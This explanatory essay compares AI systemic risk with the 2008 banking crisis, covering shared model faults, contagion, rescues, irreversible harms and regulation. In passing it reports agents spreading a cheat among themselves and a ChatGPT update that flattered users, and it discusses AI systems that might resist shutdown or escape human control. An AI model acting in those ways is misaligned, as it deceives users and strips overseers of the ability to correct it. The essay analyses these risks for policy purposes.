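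Identical copies also have an advantage, because a developer that finds a flaw can correct it in every copy it controls, while no bank could retrain all its traders overnight. But someone has to notice the flaw first. Vaid's agents behaved well alone but badly in teams, so even thorough tests of a single agent would have missed the problem.

### Why AI failures may be easier to contain

When an AI lab fails, its competitors gain customers, whereas a bank's failure often hurts its competitors because they lent to it or because their own depositors panic. Labs do have financial ties to chip makers and cloud companies, and a default among these companies could close a lab, but it would not introduce a flaw into any other lab's model.

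Customers can often switch models as well. A company whose AI supplier goes down may be able to send the same requests to another developer's model or run a downloadable one on its own computers. Switching keeps the customer working and does not harm the model left behind, whereas withdrawals from a weak bank turn its trouble into a collapse. The bank-run comparison therefore makes AI look more fragile than it is in a simple outage.

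The case is weaker when customers all switch at once, since the remaining developers may not have enough computing capacity. It is also weaker when nobody can tell that a model is wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a legal test of 15 models. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a good alternative nearly always existed. Yet a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%. On the questions the models got wrong, those that erred chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A customer who trusted an answer because the models agreed on it would often have seen no reason to switch.

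### How far finance's mathematics still applies

Even without debts between labs, parts of financial theory carry over. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, treat agents that share a model much as a bank treats borrowers who face the same recession. Both work for the Federal Reserve but were writing in a personal capacity. Suppose a fault in the shared model strikes with probability *p* and costs *M* per agent, while each agent's unrelated faults cost *m* on average. Over the worst share *w* of all periods, the average loss per agent in a very large group approaches

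*m* + *Mp*/*w*,

provided that *p* is no larger than *w*. If *m* is 1, *M* is 100 and the shared fault strikes in 0.5% of periods, the worst 1% of periods bring an average loss of 51. Half of those periods contain the shared fault and half do not. Adding more agents averages out their separate faults but leaves the 50 from the shared one untouched. Without a shared fault, the figure would approach 1.

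Nagaraj and Lee also borrow a threshold from epidemic models. An outbreak can spread widely only if the average number of links per agent, multiplied by the chance that a compromise crosses each link, exceeds 1. With six links per agent and a 10% chance, the product is 0.6 and the outbreak dies out. At 25% it is 1.5, and an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 58% of the agents. Splitting the agents into four isolated groups would limit an outbreak from a single starting point to about 15% of the total, much as separate pairs protected the banks.

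An attacker who starts in all four groups defeats this protection. Agents that can still message one another may also pass on a harmful idea after engineers have cut the technical links. The chance of transmission is hard to estimate, because in Vaid's experiments the same cheat spread far more readily when the file marked it as accepted. Nagaraj and Lee show which quantities matter, but they stress that their numbers are illustrative, and nobody has yet measured those quantities in deployed AI systems.

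### Limits on dependence on one supplier

They advise limiting shared dependence on any one foundation model before a problem occurs. Finance has a similar rule. As Acemoglu and colleagues note, the American reforms after 2008 limited how much a firm may have at stake with any single counterparty. For large US banks, the usual ceiling is 25% of their core capital. The rule works because the possible loss and the capital that would absorb it are both measured in dollars.

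A similar ceiling for AI could backfire. If four hospitals each use a different AI supplier, one faulty model stops one hospital. If each hospital instead divides its departments equally among all four suppliers, the same fault stops a quarter of every hospital. This is better if a hospital can manage without a quarter of its departments. If it can't, all four hospitals close, just as all four banks failed when they had spread a large loss among themselves. A ceiling on each hospital's use of one supplier would push hospitals to divide their departments this way whether or not they could withstand the loss.

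Counting suppliers would also overstate the protection, because Kohli's nine models were equivalent to only about two independent ones. The requirement to prepare a replacement transfers better to AI. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, does not cap their dependence on technology suppliers, but it requires them to assess that dependence and plan how to leave suppliers that support important services. For an AI model, such a plan is of little use until someone has checked that the replacement does not fail on the same cases and that staff can switch to it in time.

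## Could the damage be repaired afterwards?

After a banking crisis has begun, governments can still use a backstop, which is a public promise or power to absorb losses or restore funding. In 2008 the American backstop combined emergency loans, guarantees and public capital. AI would need a similar backstop for failures that nobody prevented or contained.

### How the 2008 rescue worked

The bank described earlier, with assets of 100 and debts of 96, had to sell 60 of its securities when its lenders raised their haircut. A central bank can prevent such a sale by lending the 96 itself, with the same securities as collateral. A central bank that lends to sound institutions when nobody else will is called a lender of last resort.

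The Federal Reserve's emergency loans peaked at more than $1 trillion in late 2008, according to *Federal Reserve System* (2011), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office. Several programmes required borrowers to post collateral worth more than the loan, and the others required them to pledge highly rated assets. None of the programmes that had closed by July 2011 had lost money.

Guarantees cost even less, because a saver who trusts the guarantee has no reason to withdraw, so the government seldom has to pay. In October 2008 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, promised to cover newly issued bank debt and some large deposits. At their peak, these guarantees covered almost $350 billion of debt and over $800 billion of deposits, and the banks paid far more in fees than the agency lost, according to the FDIC's *The Temporary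 Liquidity Guarantee Program*. The Treasury also guaranteed money market funds, which held more than $3.5 trillion of savings. It paid out nothing and earned about $1.2 billion, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces Expiration of Guarantee Program for Money Market Funds* (2009).

Loans and guarantees do not help a bank whose assets are worth less than its debts. If the securities in the example are really worth only 93, the bank is 3 short, and another loan just adds to what it owes. Adding 7 in new capital would restore the original cushion of 4. Congress authorised $700 billion for this and other purposes through the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), and cut the limit to $475 billion in 2010. GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2023) reports that the government ultimately spent $443.5 billion and recovered all but $31.1 billion.

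| TARP money went to | Spent ($ billion) | Final result ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks, through the main capital programme | 204.9 | Gain of 16.3 |
| Car makers | 79.7 | Loss of 12.1 |
| The insurer AIG | 67.8 | Loss of 15.2 |
| Homeowners | 31.4 | Loss of 31.4 |
| Community lenders | 0.6 | Loss of 0.1 |
| Other programmes | 59.1 | Gain of 11.4 |

TARP's largest loss came from aid to homeowners, who did not have to repay it. The government also lost money on TARP's support for AIG, but more than made up for it by selling other AIG shares it had received outside the program. CBO (2024), Congress's budget office, estimates a net gain of $9 billion on all TARP support for financial institutions. Almost 500 banks still failed between 2008 and 2013, costing the deposit insurance fund about $73 billion, according to the FDIC.

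The rescue worked because the panic had left banks short of dollars, and the Federal Reserve can create dollars. Its balance sheet had grown by $1.4 trillion by its peak in December 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Turmoil*. The central bank cannot run out of money to lend, although fear of inflation limits how much it lends.

Central banks can supply money in a banking crisis, but Mehta points out that nothing equivalent exists for a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. No authority can supply something that would end the harm once such a system has spread, so prevention matters more than it does in banking.

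### What the rescue did not repair

This contrast makes the damage from the financial crisis look more repairable than it was. The US lost 8.8 million jobs, and in 2009 lenders were foreclosing on 2.8 million mortgages, almost four times the number in 2005. The FDIC cites estimates of lost output ranging from more than $10 trillion to $14 trillion. *The Financial Crisis at 10* (Barnichon, Matthes and Ziegenbein, 2018) concluded that output would probably never return to its earlier trend, and estimated the lifetime loss at about $70,000 per American. These estimates of lost output depend on a guess about how the economy would have grown without the crisis. If the housing boom had pushed growth above a sustainable rate, the true loss is smaller.

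The evidence on health is mixed. In *Lives Versus Livelihoods*, Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues compared parts of the US where the recession was more and less severe. They estimated that a rise in unemployment as large as the recession's cut yearly death rates by 2.3%, and that the effect lasted at least ten years. Cleaner air seems to have caused much of the drop. According to Future of Capitalism's *The Great Recession Was Good for Health* (2024), they caution that death rates may miss other damage to health, particularly among younger people. Comparing places also cannot detect harm that was equally bad everywhere. Reeves, McKee and Stuckler estimated in 2014 that the recession brought at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America. They inferred this from departures from earlier trends, and those departures may have had other causes too.

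The 2008 backstop stopped the panic but did not repair all the harm. A fair test for AI is therefore whether anyone could stop a failure and whether people could rebuild afterwards, rather than whether all the damage could be repaired.

### Failures that developers can reverse

Many AI failures are easier to stop than a bank run. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it or go back to the previous version. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their bad ideas, and began restoring the old version three days later. But withdrawing a product does not repair the damage it has already done. Withdrawing CrowdStrike's faulty update, for example, did not by itself fix the computers that had already crashed.

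Shutdown also takes preparation. Large banks must write "living wills", plans for winding themselves down without a public rescue, and Mehta wants AI labs to do the same for dangerous models. A lab that wrote such a plan would learn which of its systems depend on the model before having to switch it off. Mehta notes that Anthropic's 2023 safety policy included commitments to pause in some circumstances, but that a 2026 rewrite replaced them with safety roadmaps and risk reports.

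In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor urged governments to put resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks and recover, ahead of restricting who can have powerful AI. They argued that restrictions concentrate the technology in a few companies, creating single points of failure, whereas better-secured software helps against many kinds of attack. They also expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, which leaves time for correction. This is a good argument about failures that people notice early and can stop by switching the system off, and for these the comparison with 2008 overstates the risk from AI.

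### Harms that nobody can undo

An irreversible harm is damage that no later payment or action can undo, and death is the most familiar kind. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports that seven families sued AI developers in November 2025, alleging that chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide. Courts can award damages for a death and developers can change the product, so society recovers from such harms even though the victims do not.

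Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, is irreversible in another way. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, and a developer that publishes them or loses them to a thief cannot recall the copies. It can offer a safer version but cannot make anyone switch. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) contrasts this with drugs that fail their trials, which stay on the shelf with little risk that someone will seize them for another use.

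The damage from published weights depends on what the model can do. If it finds flaws in software, the software's owners can fix them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that severe biological threats may be much harder to manage because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders.

A lasting loss of human control would be worse, because people could no longer shut down or correct the systems causing the harm. After extinction, nobody would be left to repair the damage. For these two outcomes, Mehta's point fully holds, and the comparison with 2008 understates the risk from AI.

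Experts disagree about how likely either outcome is. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argue that building superhuman AI with current methods would almost certainly cause human extinction. In September 2026 some current and former Anthropic employees said they saw a real risk that AI would wipe out humanity. Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) adds that cynics can see why AI labs might talk up the power of their technology before selling shares to the public. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a catastrophic loss of control speculative.

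Researchers and forecasters estimate a lower risk than Yudkowsky and Soares do, but not a negligible one. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and the median answer was a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median forecaster with a strong record gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, while the median specialist gave 3%. These estimates predate today's models, and there are no past cases to check them against.

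Even a small probability matters a great deal when the loss is permanent. Suppose that one danger has a 2% chance each year of destroying 10% of that year's output, and that another has a 0.2% chance each year of ending all output for good. In the first year, both have an expected loss of 0.2% of output. Over a century, however, the chance of permanent ruin is

1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18%.

| | 2% yearly chance of losing 10% | 0.2% yearly chance of losing everything for good |
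|---|---|---|
| Expected loss in the first year | 0.2% of output | 0.2% of output |
| Chance of at least one event in a century | 87% | 18% |
| Expected loss over a century | 0.2 years' output | 9.5 years' output |

The last row ignores economic growth and assumes that output recovers a year after each 10% loss. If those losses were permanent, the average output left after a century would be the same for both dangers, about 82% of the original. But a world that had suffered two 10% losses, the average number, would still have 81% of its output and people who could rebuild. The other danger carries an 82% chance of losing nothing over the century and an 18% chance of losing everything. The probabilities are invented, but the example shows why expected yearly loss is a poor measure of a danger that could cause total, permanent loss.

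### Can money stand in for a backstop?

A January 2026 proposal in AI Frontiers would cover extreme AI accidents with catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors would put money into a separate fund, and an AI developer would pay them yearly interest. If a defined disaster occurred, the fund would pay for the damage and the investors would lose some or all of their money.

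The contract has to define what counts as a disaster. Waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate but slow. Releasing the money after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would be faster, but the event might not be a real catastrophe. The proposal combines the two by having the event move the money into escrow and a court decide whether to pay it out.

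The bonds would cover very little at first. The proposal assumes an expected yearly loss of 2% of the fund and adds four to six times that amount to compensate investors for the uncertainty, so developers would pay 10% to 14% of the fund a year. If five labs each paid $10 million, their $50 million would support a fund of about $350 million to $500 million. Even $500 million is only 0.005% of $10 trillion, the low end of the estimates of output lost after 2008. According to the proposal, the fund could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

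Its stronger argument is that labs would have an incentive to improve safety, because those with better safety ratings would pay less. But investors can lose no more than they put in, whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $1 trillion, so a bond's price is a poor measure of the risk of the largest disasters. It is the poorest measure of extinction risk, because nobody could collect after extinction.

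A former investment-bank trader has proposed reserves instead. Labs would set aside 1% to 3% of the revenue from a narrow model with mostly verified outputs, and 20% to 35% or more for a highly capable model whose reasoning nobody can check. A critic replied that banks hold capital because their failures are financial, whereas people who worry about misaligned AI mainly fear extinction. The trader agreed that the non-financial risks matter more, but defended reserves as a measure that governments can actually use. The proposal would miss the important case of a model that a lab uses only internally, since it earns no revenue from customers.

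### Do expected rescues encourage risk?

TARP's accounts leave out the effect of rescues on later behaviour. Lenders who expect the government to protect them have little reason to look for safe banks, so banks can borrow cheaply for risky business. Economists call this moral hazard. In *Ending Bailouts, at Last*, Cochrane and Seru (2024) compare it to a town that builds a great firehouse, where people then start storing gasoline in their basements. They think the worst outcome comes when everyone expects a rescue and the government cannot provide one.

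AI companies may hope for a financial rescue. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" for investment in AI infrastructure, then backed away from the idea after a public outcry, according to the Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*. Such a rescue would protect investors if the spending failed to pay off, but it would not reverse harm done by a model. No lab can count on a government to reverse that harm, so the prospect of rescue is a weaker motive for recklessness about AI accidents than about bank losses.

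Labs have reasons to take risks even without the prospect of a bailout. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so if a disaster is large enough, other people bear the remaining losses. A lab that expects to correct faults after release also has a reason to release early. If nobody can correct the fault, the lab has no remedy, like Cochrane and Seru's town after the firehouse has burned down.

### Learning when the first failure could be final

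Financial regulation has advanced largely through disasters. The panic of 1907 led to the Federal Reserve, the bank failures of 1933 led to deposit insurance, and the 2008 crisis led to the Dodd-Frank Act. Cochrane and Seru doubt that these reforms worked, and point to new rescues in 2020 and 2023. Still, the economy survived each crisis and could be reformed afterwards.

Drug regulation developed in a similar way. The American law of 1906 gave officials no power to veto most new medicines. Review before sale was introduced in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness was required from 1962. Crises helped bring about both changes. Carpenter and Ezell favour learning from experience with AI rules too, but they acknowledge that the most severe harms might create conditions that are hard to escape.

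If the first large failure could be final, regulators have to learn from near misses and tests, and sometimes act on evidence they would normally consider thin, which means more false alarms. Carpenter and Ezell warn against adopting the strictest rule merely because someone can imagine the end of the world, and say that any such scenario should allow for humanity's best response. They also warn against assuming that the worst event so far is the worst possible. Years of chatbot faults that developers corrected within days would reveal little about a system that resists correction.

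In aviation and medicine, unlike banking, regulators examine the product before the public uses it. Amodei wants AI rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release. Amodei previously supported disclosure laws because the risks were too unclear for detailed rules, but he now thinks the evidence justifies binding ones. He adds that the most powerful systems may soon resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, and would then need stricter controls.

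Carpenter and Ezell doubt that approval would work as well for AI as it does for medicines. A drug regulator examines a fixed molecule, knows to look for harms such as liver damage, and can estimate their frequency from large trials. But a customer can alter an AI model after approval by retraining it or connecting it to new tools, and nobody knows how to put probabilities on its worst effects. Labs may also fail to disclose tests, or even whole models, to regulators. Follow-up is imperfect even for medicines. Five years after the US approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 studies they had promised.

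Carpenter and Ezell don't claim that these obstacles are permanent. Training a frontier model, for example, takes so much computing power that regulators may be able to detect it. For irreversible harm, approval also has an advantage over reserves and bonds, because it can stop a dangerous step before anyone takes it. A government can order a company to withdraw a model from its own servers, but it cannot recall published weights, so publishing weights should face a stricter test than offering access through a website. The dangerous step can also come before public release, so a system that might resist shutdown needs testing before the lab gives it wide access to the lab's computers.
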